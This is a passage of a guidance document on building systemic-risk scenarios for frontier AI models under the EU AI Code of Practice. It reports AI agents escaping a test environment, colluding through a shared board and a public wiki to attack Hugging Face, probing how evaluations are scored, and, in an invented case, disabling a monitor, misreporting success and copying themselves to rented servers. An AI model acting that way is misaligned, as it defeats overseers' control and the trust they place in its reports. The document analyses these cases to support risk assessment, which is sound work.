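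A developer must send its first report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. The first report must describe the chain of events, but the analysis of root causes can come later. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends the final version within 60 days after that. Early reports may therefore be wrong about why something happened, and a scenario based on one should stay provisional.

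The Code covers near misses in much less detail, and signatories have to report them only as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident. A developer can therefore keep a narrowly avoided disaster to itself, and competitors with the same problem will not find out. In aviation, pilots and controllers report near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. AI developers would benefit from a similar system. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, in November 2026 ten of them, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a declaration called the Paris call, in which they promised to provide early warnings. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promise.

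The line between a serious incident and a near miss also needs attention. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. If an agent breaks into a network and leaves without doing damage, a developer might argue that the Act doesn't require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

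### What the AI Office and the Scientific Panel know

The AI Office receives Model Reports and incident reports from all signatories, so it could notice a pattern that no single developer can see. For example, three developers might each report one odd case of agents working together and treat it as a curiosity, but the office would see all three. Confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on, but it could still tell developers to check for that kind of behaviour without naming those who reported it.

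The regulator's requests for information are also useful hints about where it thinks the evidence is thin. For example, it may ask how a developer monitors use after release, although the question isn't itself evidence of a risk.

Silence from the office or the panel doesn't mean that a risk is small, because the office depends largely on what developers tell it.

### When the evidence conflicts

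Evidence is most likely to conflict when a developer's own tests look reassuring and experience elsewhere doesn't. Suppose a team wants to know whether its agents would leave a test environment if they found a way out. Before testing, the team estimates a 30 percent probability that they would. It then runs a test in which no agent leaves. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the agents may have recognised the test. The team thinks there would be a 50 percent chance of a clean result even if its agents were inclined to leave, so the result lowers its estimate to about 18 percent.

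Then agents running on a similar model escape from another company's test. The team judges this five times as likely if its own agents share the tendency as if they don't, so its estimate rises to about 52 percent. These figures are imprecise, but writing them down makes the team state how much a clean test should lower its estimate. If the test had been able to catch the tendency 95 percent of the time, the final estimate would have been only about 10 percent.

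The calculation also shows that the weight of any piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be if the risk were real and how likely if it weren't. An absence of complaints is weak evidence against harmful manipulation, because people who don't notice that a model has influenced them don't complain. It is stronger evidence against outages, which users notice.

Some conflicts between sources disappear once the team sees that they are evidence of different things. A model may pass a demanding test of hacking skill while its logs show hardly any attacks. Both can be right, because the test measures ability and the logs record how people have used the model so far. The developer should keep the risk on its list and record in the scenario that attackers haven't yet taken up the model, which could change within weeks. Likewise, psychiatrists may doubt that a chatbot causes dependence while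 heavy users report that they can't stop. The users know more about their own experience but less than the psychiatrists about what else could explain it.

When members of a panel still disagree, the developer should not average their estimates. If some think a scenario is "almost impossible" and others think it is "quite likely", another experiment is needed. Until then, the developer should use the more worrying view if the harm would be severe.

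### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested almost every kind of evidence in the Code. It began while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start to 9 July, when an agent got from its test environment to the open internet. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. If OpenAI had no earlier reason to suspect them, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have run out on 25 July. Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian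 Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Early accounts described a single agent, but an independent investigation published by METR on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

Accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. According to Hardwareluxx, they were looking for the solution to the benchmark. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. The difference matters because a developer that believed the first account might simply store the answers somewhere safer, and agents trying to understand the scoring would still have a reason to attack. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning,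 so its account deserves more weight, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted.

Most of the risk sources involved in the attack were already in the Code's Appendix 1.3. They include offensive cyber skills, autonomous operation, access to tools, weak human oversight, "colluding" with other models, and "lawlessness", which the Code defines partly as acting without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of others. A team could have had all of these on a checklist and still not have imagined the attack, because it depended on their combination.

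The case should have led developers to add or change several scenarios:

- A typical cyber scenario begins with a criminal who misuses a model. Here nobody had any criminal intention, so developers need one in which an agent attacks an outside company while pursuing an ordinary task.
- Scenarios that start on the day of release miss harm that begins in a test. They should start as soon as a model has dangerous abilities and some way of affecting the world.
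- A scenario with one agent should have a version with hundreds that share what they learn. Oversight that can follow one agent may fail against a group.
- If agents try to learn how their tests work, the test results may be wrong. Developers need a scenario in which they release a dangerous model because its agents had manipulated the evaluation.

Some evidence for the third scenario existed before the attack. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The last edit came a week before Hardwareluxx's start date for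 the Hugging Face attack.

A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but declined to say when it was filed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the edits before July. Anyone who knew about them would have had good reason to write a scenario in which agents coordinate through a public website. Testing a single agent could not have provided evidence of such coordination, and the traces were on the open web, where the Code expects developers to look.

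Whether the Act's research exemption covers incidents like these is disputed. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official believes the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx adds that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The dispute has little bearing on how signatories identify risks, because the Code requires them to use relevant information about incidents and near misses when they compile their lists, whether or not the Act required anyone to report them.

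### How new evidence changes the search

A revised scenario should make a developer look for evidence it hadn't thought to seek. In the Hugging Face case, the cycle might run as follows.

| New evidence | Change to the scenarios | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked an outside company during a test | Add an attack without a criminal user, before release | Signs of outside access in the logs of earlier tests |
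| Hundreds of agents coordinated | Replace the single agent with a group | Messages between agents, and traces on public websites |
| The agents wanted to understand the scoring | Add a scenario in which agents distort their evaluation | Attempts to find the scoring rules, and scores that look too good |
| About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join in | Describe the conditions under which agents join an attack | Differences in instructions, access or timing between the two groups |

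Apparently prompted by OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. Without OpenAI's incident, it might not have searched those logs for months. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that checked a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of finding any. The rate is also weak evidence of how the models behave when they get the opportunity, because most of the runs may have had no internet connection. If only 300 did, the rate among connected runs would be one in 100. Anthropic's next step would be to count the connected runs, and a developer with no incidents in its logs should do the same before it concludes that its agents behave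 better.

New evidence can also narrow a scenario. Suppose a developer searches its logs and finds that agents coordinated only where they could write to a shared space. It can then limit the scenario to those conditions and focus its monitoring on shared spaces, including public ones such as wikis. It should also check periodically whether agents have found another way to communicate, since monitoring only shared spaces would miss it.

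## What a risk scenario contains

Measure 2.2 of the Code, a single sentence, requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk, with an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which gives a safety team almost no guidance on what to include.

The definition of "appropriate" is more helpful. Samwald and colleagues define it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a scenario is good enough if the developer can use it in the later steps. Several provisions on those steps depend on scenarios and indicate what a scenario must contain.

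### Working backwards from the rest of the Code

A risk scenario needs a starting condition, a harm and at least a rough route from one to the other. Under Measure 3.3, signatories build their risk modelling on their scenarios. Risk modelling specifies the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and a team can't specify a pathway without knowing where it begins and ends.

Appendix 3.2(1) requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities during tests. If the scenario mentions only "malicious actors", testers can't tell whether to imitate a teenager with a chatbot subscription or a team of engineers who can retrain the model. The glossary contains a more precise description, written for the separate purpose of protecting models from theft. It describes non-state attackers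 as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

Appendix 2.2(1) lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one only if, among other things, the signatory foresees no "materially different" scenario for the new model. To make that comparison, the signatory must have written down which features of the model and its surroundings matter. A scenario as vague as "criminals attack critical infrastructure" would fit both a model that only answers questions and one that operates computers by itself, so a signatory could claim that the scenario had not changed. The signatory would still have to compare benchmark scores and other known differences between the models.

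Since Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, a scenario should end in a harm that someone can measure or at least rank. It should also state its assumptions about how people will use the model, because the developer needs those assumptions for its Model Report.

All this is inference, and a developer could argue that one paragraph per risk satisfies Measure 2.2. CADE's summary of the Signatory Taskforce's July 2026 meeting mentions no guidance on scenarios.

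### Scenarios and related terms

Developers can easily confuse a scenario with the risk it illustrates, or with related tests and thresholds. The table's example is a ransomware attack, in which software locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays.

| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A type of large-scale harm | Criminals use the model for large-scale attacks on critical systems |
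| Risk source | Something that might give rise to the risk | The model's hacking skill, or weak safeguards |
| Scenario | One concrete way the risk could materialise | A low-skilled group attacks a region's hospitals, and patients miss urgent treatment |
| Risk model | A structured account of the pathways and how their steps depend on each other | A diagram that branches according to whether staff detect the intruders and whether backups work |
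| Risk tier | A measurable level used to judge whether the risk is acceptable | The model solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours |
| Evaluation | A test of the model | Novices attack a mock hospital network, some with the model and some without |

The tier in the table is based on one in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model could reach this tier while its developer keeps it on a secure server that no criminal can use. The tier describes only an ability, so the scenario must also explain who gets hold of that ability and what they do with it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

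An evaluation usually covers only some of a scenario's steps. The novices' trial could measure how much the model helps them break in, but not how long a hospital can treat patients without its computers. The scenario helps the team choose the right test, because a general test can miss the ability the scenario depends on. Vanschoren gives the example of a general reasoning benchmark that doesn't reveal a model's knowledge of how to make dangerous biological material.

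Touzet and colleagues use the term "risk modelling" for both building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm. The Code puts these two tasks in separate measures, with risk modelling as its own measure between them.

### The parts of a scenario

Touzet and colleagues define a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events that leads from a single hazard to a concrete harm. They want it to name the hazard and the conditions that must already hold, list the intermediate events in causal order, identify where barriers may succeed or fail, and state the final harm. Combined with what the Code's other provisions require, this gives eight parts:

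- **Actor or initiating condition.** For misuse, this is who acts, with what skill, money and motive. For an accident or loss of control there may be no hostile actor, and the scenario might start with an ordinary task that someone gives an agent.
- **Access and deployment setting.** The team states which version of the model is involved, how the actor reaches it, which tools it can use and which safeguards are on.
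- **Capability or propensity.** This is what the model must be able or inclined to do for the scenario to work.
- **Ordered steps.** Each step should make the next one possible, and the steps should include what people do as well as what the model does.
- **Existing barriers.** These include the developer's own safeguards and outside defences, such as a bank's fraud checks.
- **Harm and its scale.** The scenario should say who suffers, how many of them there are and for how long.
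- **Assumptions.** These are the claims that the team believes but hasn't established.
- **What would show the scenario to be wrong.** The team names observations that would make it drop or rewrite the scenario.

Touzet and colleagues found that published examples don't usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. A scenario that ends when an attacker has a working tool gives no basis for estimating how many people would be harmed.

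Measure 7.2 requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It makes sense to record such conditions for each scenario, along with any that would make the scenario less worrying. Developers may be most tempted to leave out this part of a scenario, because people dislike planning for being wrong.

### Scenarios in other fields

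IEC 31010, *Risk management* (IEC, 2019), is a companion to ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. The electrotechnical standards body IEC publishes it jointly with ISO as guidance on choosing and applying techniques for assessing risk. Scenario analysis is one of the many techniques it lists, alongside fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams.

Companies typically use scenario analysis to prepare for possible futures, such as one in which energy prices double. According to *Scenario Analysis*, a guide from Hamburg University of Technology, the technique came from the military and combines quantitative and qualitative forecasts while excluding developments that contradict each other. Airmic, an association of risk managers, describes it as forward-looking "what if" work that makes leaders confront their assumptions. AI developers can use both ideas, but their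 scenarios need to explain how a harm comes about as well as describe a possible future.

Developers also need to be careful with ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and counts positive effects as well as negative ones. Touzet and colleagues consider the standard less relevant to advanced AI because it mainly covers managing an organisation's own risks. A developer that followed the standard too literally might write a scenario that ends in a lawsuit or lost customers, whereas the Code addresses harm to the public.

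Nuclear engineering is a closer model. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a power station losing its connection to the grid. They then draw an event tree, which branches on whether each safety function works, for example whether the emergency generators start and whether the cooling system keeps running. Three such functions give up to eight sequences, some of which end in damage to the reactor core. To find out why the generators might fail, the analysts draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to its causes and shows the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause it.

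AI developers can ask at every step which barrier might hold, as engineers do, but they can't answer as precisely. Engineers have designs and failure records for their pumps and generators, whereas Touzet and colleagues note that nobody has a complete blueprint of a model's internal logic. They add that attackers learn, so someone who has failed 100 times will make the next attempt differently.

### A scenario card: ransomware against regional hospitals

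The example card below and its figures are invented. Its structure draws on *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. One covers ransomware attacks by criminals in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. The card uses a weaker group because the Code's entry on cyber offence includes lowering the barriers to entry. The developer adds probabilities when it estimates the risk, so the card contains none.

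| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | Cyber offence |
| Actor | Five criminals who have committed online fraud but never broken into a network. They have €20,000 and three months, and they want money. |
| Access and setting | Paid accounts on the developer's public service, under false names. The model can use tools and work for hours. Safeguards are on, but the group gets past some of them. |
| Capability | Persuasive writing, help with technical problems that would otherwise stop the group, and work on many targets at once |
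| Steps | 1. The group selects 40 regional hospitals. 2. It deceives staff into giving it access. 3. It extends its access within the networks. 4. In one week, it locks the records and booking systems of six neighbouring hospitals. 5. They postpone treatment and send patients elsewhere, but nearby hospitals are soon full. |
| Barriers | The model's refusals and the developer's account monitoring (steps 1–3); staff training and login checks (step 2); intrusion detection (step 3); backups (step 4); spare capacity nearby (step 5) |
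| Harm and scale | Hospitals serving 1.2 million people work on paper for two weeks. They postpone 3,000 operations, some patients die because of delays, and the attack costs €60 million. |
| Assumptions | The group couldn't do this without the model, and it can't cheaply hire equivalent help. Nearby hospitals have little room. |
| What would show it to be wrong | Novices with the model get no further in a realistic trial than novices without it; similar groups already hire help that is just as good; or hospitals restore their systems within a day in an exercise. |
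| Similar cases | Low-skilled groups that extort other local emergency services |
| Review | After a relevant incident, a change in the model's tools or access, or six months |

The harm depends on how many hospitals the group attacks, how close together they are, and how quickly the attacks follow one another. If the group locks one hospital's systems each month, patients can go to the next town, but if it locks six neighbouring hospitals in a week, they lose that option. The harm can then be many times greater than from six attacks spread over six months. A scenario about a single hospital would leave out this combined effect, which is what makes the attack systemic.

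The most doubtful assumption is that the group can't cheaply hire equivalent help. If it can, the attack is still possible, but the model contributes little to it. The developer should check this assumption before building an expensive test.

In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues separate four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful one does. In this scenario, the model could affect all four. For example, if the group could prepare attacks on only four hospitals without the model's help but 40 with it, the expected number of break-ins rises tenfold even if the success rate stays the same. A team that asked only whether the model makes the criminals more skilful would miss this increase.

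The card omits technical methods, so a developer could probably publish a version of it. The people who design the tests need more detail, which belongs in a restricted annex. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that takes a similar approach. That framework describes threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome but withholds the full details of their steps while the developer works out how to balance transparency and security.

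### How many scenarios are enough?

Even a single risk has many possible scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion to the cyber study, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe each cyberattack by its actor, target and type. Their example lists produce 560 combinations. They remove unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour types of attack that have been common. They then choose scenarios that cover the different ways AI might help attackers: new skills, greater speed and scale, and attacks that were previously impossible. The cyber study selected nine scenarios after several rounds of review with four security experts.

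That team devoted a whole project to one kind of risk, so its nine scenarios are not a standard for everyone. A developer with six identified risks and nine scenarios for each would have 54 to model and keep up to date. The Code's principle of proportionality allows a developer to write fewer scenarios for a risk that simple tests can largely rule out. But Measure 2.2 refers to "scenarios" in the plural, and a developer would struggle to justify a single scenario for a serious risk that could arise in very different ways.

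If the set of scenarios is small, each one has to represent many others. Two cases belong together if the model gives the same decisive help, the attacker faces the same barriers and the harm is of a similar kind and size. To check a group, the team can ask whether a new safeguard would affect all its members about equally. The hospital card can represent an attack on several ambulance dispatch centres, but not a state's attack on a power grid, because skilled attackers need different help from the model and face different defences.

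Grouping also affects the estimate. If hospitals account for a fifth of the expected harm from attacks of this type, a developer that treats its estimate for hospitals as the total omits the other four-fifths. The card should therefore record roughly what share of the group it covers, even if the figure is a guess.

A systematic method of selecting scenarios can also exclude important ones. Murray and colleagues use a scale of attackers that runs from hobbyists to states. A team that relied on this scale alone would have had no category for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which had no human attacker. Murray and colleagues do add some novel scenarios to the historically common ones, and they intend their methodology to cover loss of control too. A developer should likewise reserve a few scenarios for cases that don't fit its categories.

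### How much detail helps?

Breaking a scenario into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and to match with a test. It can also show where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues point out that detail can make the scenario as a whole less accurate. An expert asked whether criminals will get into a hospital's network can draw on general knowledge of how often such attempts succeed. If the question becomes whether a nurse will open a phishing message, the team has excluded entry through a supplier without saying so. Experts may also imagine different versions of a narrow step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

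They use several rules to decide when to split a step:

- Continue until an expert can estimate each step and every important way in which AI helps is visible.
- Omit steps that the harm doesn't require. How the criminals launder the ransom has no effect on the patients, so the hospital card leaves it out.
- Don't count the same failure twice.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, since that path needs its own scenario.
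- Leave a step whole if there are good data on how often it succeeds but not on how.

#### Vivid stories and long chains

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, which could also happen without an invasion.

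People discussing the hospital card could easily make the same error. The exact story, with five criminals, 40 targets and six locked hospitals, will almost certainly never happen. The developer needs to know how likely it is that some event in the group will happen. It can ask experts about the general case before showing them the card, or write a second story in which the same harm comes about in a different way.

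Splitting a scenario into many steps can make it look less likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, multiplying those probabilities gives about 11 percent. That figure is too low if an attacker who fails at one step can try again or find a way round it. A developer could make almost any scenario look remote by adding steps.

### Plausible cases and worst cases

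A team that writes only plausible scenarios may never examine the rare disasters that justify assessing some risks. If it writes only worst cases, critics can dismiss the exercise as fiction, and the team may overlook more ordinary attacks that would together do more damage. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other events are.

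For each serious risk, a developer could therefore write at least one scenario that specialists consider realistic in the next year and one at the limit of what they find credible. In a severe version of the hospital scenario, the criminals might lock the computer systems of 30 hospitals during a winter flu epidemic. Each step would still need a mechanism and some supporting evidence. The scenario can't just assume that every barrier fails on the same day, unless the barriers share a weakness. If one contractor runs the backups for all 30 hospitals, a single break-in could disable all the backups, which makes the severe case much more credible.

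The developer should also consider what happens if its own safeguards fail, because the Model Report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. A scenario in which the model refuses harmful requests covers only the first of these, so the developer also needs a version in which criminals have removed or bypassed the refusals.

### When to stop

A developer can stop adding scenarios to a risk when each new candidate involves a type of actor, form of access, capability and set of barriers that an existing card covers, and would cause no worse harm. It can stop adding detail to a scenario when more detail would not change an estimate or the design of a test.

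People who have worked on a set of scenarios for weeks are poor judges of whether it is complete. A better check is to have someone new try to match the scenario cards to 20 recent incidents and near misses that the team didn't use when writing them. If 19 fit a card and the last is a slight variation on one, the set is probably good enough for now. If five don't fit any card, the team needs to write more scenarios. This check can't reveal harms without precedent because it relies on past events.

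## How scenarios differ among the four specified risks

A developer can use the same card for all four specified risks, but the parts that need the most thought and the best evidence depend on the risk. The hospital card in the previous section begins with an actor, five criminals who want money. A loss-of-control scenario may have no actor. A manipulation scenario may have an actor but no single moment when the harm occurs, because the harm builds up over months of conversations that each shift opinion slightly.

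| Risk | What the scenario turns on | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Which barrier the model lowers, and for whom | Whether advice on a screen leads to success in a laboratory |
| Cyber offence | How many targets, how fast, and with how little human direction | Whether results from simulated networks hold against defenders who respond |
| Loss of control | Whether propensity, capability and opportunity coincide | Whether small failures in tests say anything about large ones |
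| Harmful manipulation | How many people the model reaches, how often and for how long | Whether short-term effects on individuals add up across a population |

### CBRN: which barrier, and for whom

Anyone who wants to kill many people with a biological or chemical weapon needs knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid attracting attention. A chatbot can explain and troubleshoot, but it can't supply materials or do the lab work. A CBRN scenario therefore has to specify which of these barriers the model lowers and which people that barrier was stopping.

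The same help from a model can add far more risk with one actor than with another. In a hypothetical attack with four barriers, a novice has a 10 percent chance of overcoming each, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of overcoming all four. An expert has an 80 percent chance at three of the barriers and a 10 percent chance at the last, or about 5 percent overall. If a model raises the chance at the last barrier to 50 percent for both, each becomes five times as likely to succeed, but the novice's chance rises to only 5 in 10,000, while the expert's rises to about 26 percent. It would take about 500 such novices to add as much risk as one expert. Since there are far more novices than experts, and nobody knows how many of either would attempt an attack, a developer needs scenarios for both.

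The main obstacle also varies within the category. For a nuclear weapon, it is mostly getting the fissile material, which no chatbot can provide, so a scenario about a lone novice building one makes little sense.

#### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps novices overcome the barrier of practical skill. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

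Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the other group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. This gives no sign of a benefit, but with so few successes it is also weak evidence against one. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

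Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers added this analysis because completion rates were very low, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

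A developer writing a novice scenario could use 1.4 as the central figure and 2.6 as a cautious one, but only for this barrier and for models of that generation. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, and an attacker with a year might turn better progress on the intermediate steps into more completed work, so the scenario should include how much time the attacker has.

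The trial gives little reassurance about how much a model could help experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or know what to ask next, whereas people with training can check the advice and use the good parts. If so, an expert could gain more from the same model than a novice, and a developer would need a different study to measure how much.

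The UK government had drawn a more worrying conclusion in December 2025 from two years of its own testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. This may be true of some tasks and not others. Hong's trial had a control group and a registered protocol, so it is the better basis for a numerical estimate. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found substantial uncertainty about how much these capabilities raise real-world risk, because practical barriers remain.

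### Cyber offence: scale, speed and autonomy

Criminals already break into networks without AI, so a cyber scenario has to explain what the model changes. The model might let an attacker pursue more targets at once, finish each attack sooner, or succeed with less skill and attention. Autonomy makes it easier to hit many targets within days, as in the hospital scenario, because a person who has to direct every step can run only a few attacks at a time.

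OpenAI builds autonomy into its definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

#### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has produced the best public evidence on autonomy. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours and targets a small, weakly defended company network. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control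 system. The newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive research and has stronger security controls. Its designers planted no route for the attacker to find.

| Published | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
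| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weak network to success in every completed run on a much stronger one. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

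A cyber scenario should state the attacker's computing budget as well as their skill, because the budget affects both how many attacks they can attempt and how well the model performs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, a criminal group with $20,000 could pay for about 119 attempts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's first two ranges and found that results kept improving as the models used more computation, with no sign of levelling off.

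#### What the ranges leave out

A developer cannot apply Zero Energy's success rate directly to a scenario about a real company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. It also ran without one Windows defence that worked badly in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore evidence about what a model can do once inside the network, and a scenario needs separate evidence for the initial break-in. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

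The biggest uncertainty is how the attack would fare against active defenders, which AISI's test lacked. An attack that takes 15 hours may succeed against a company that reviews its alerts once a week and fail against one that responds within an hour. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives some reason to think that avoiding detection is a separate skill. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on its evasion challenges (52 and 51 percent), but only Astra could solve Zero Energy. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because targets can be hardened to different degrees and a network without active defenders is easier to attack.

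In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, similarly warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which is probably the more relevant point for the regional hospitals in the scenario card.

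Another gap concerns who will have the capability, because safeguards protect a model only while its developer controls it. AISI found that openly downloadable models tested up to February 2026 trailed the frontier by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that this doesn't predict whether they will match the frontier's more recent jumps. A scenario in which criminals have a comparable model without safeguards may therefore become realistic within a year of a frontier release, whatever the original developer does. This is a reason to put a date on every cyber scenario. It also affects estimates of how much risk a new model adds, because the model adds less once attackers can download an equivalent.

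Cyber capabilities are getting harder to forecast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. One of them completed all six of the test suite's longest tasks every time, which left little room to measure more capable models.

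### Loss of control: scenarios without an attacker

A loss-of-control scenario can begin with an employee giving an agent a sensible task. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents undermine regulation built on the assumption that human users stand between an AI system and its effects. A scenario card that starts with an actor and a motive is based on the same assumption.

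Instead of a motive, the scenario needs a model with a propensity to act in ways its operators wouldn't want, the capability to do so successfully, and an opportunity, such as access to unmonitored servers. All three are necessary. For example, a model inclined to disable its monitoring does no harm if it can't work out how or has no access to the monitor.

In one invented case, a developer asks an agent to make a training run finish by Monday and lets it edit the code on the company's servers. The agent finds that a monitoring program slows the run, so it switches the program off and reports that it has met the deadline. Nobody restores the monitor. Over the next month, other agents work on the same servers, and some copy themselves to rented machines because their tasks finish sooner there. When one of them starts attacking outside companies for more computing power, the developer can't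 find all the copies to shut them down. None of these steps requires the model to hate anyone or have a long-term plan.

The setting can affect the outcome as much as the model does. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were trivial, but a developer that has only watched an agent among its own staff has learned little about how it will behave elsewhere.

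#### Internal use before release

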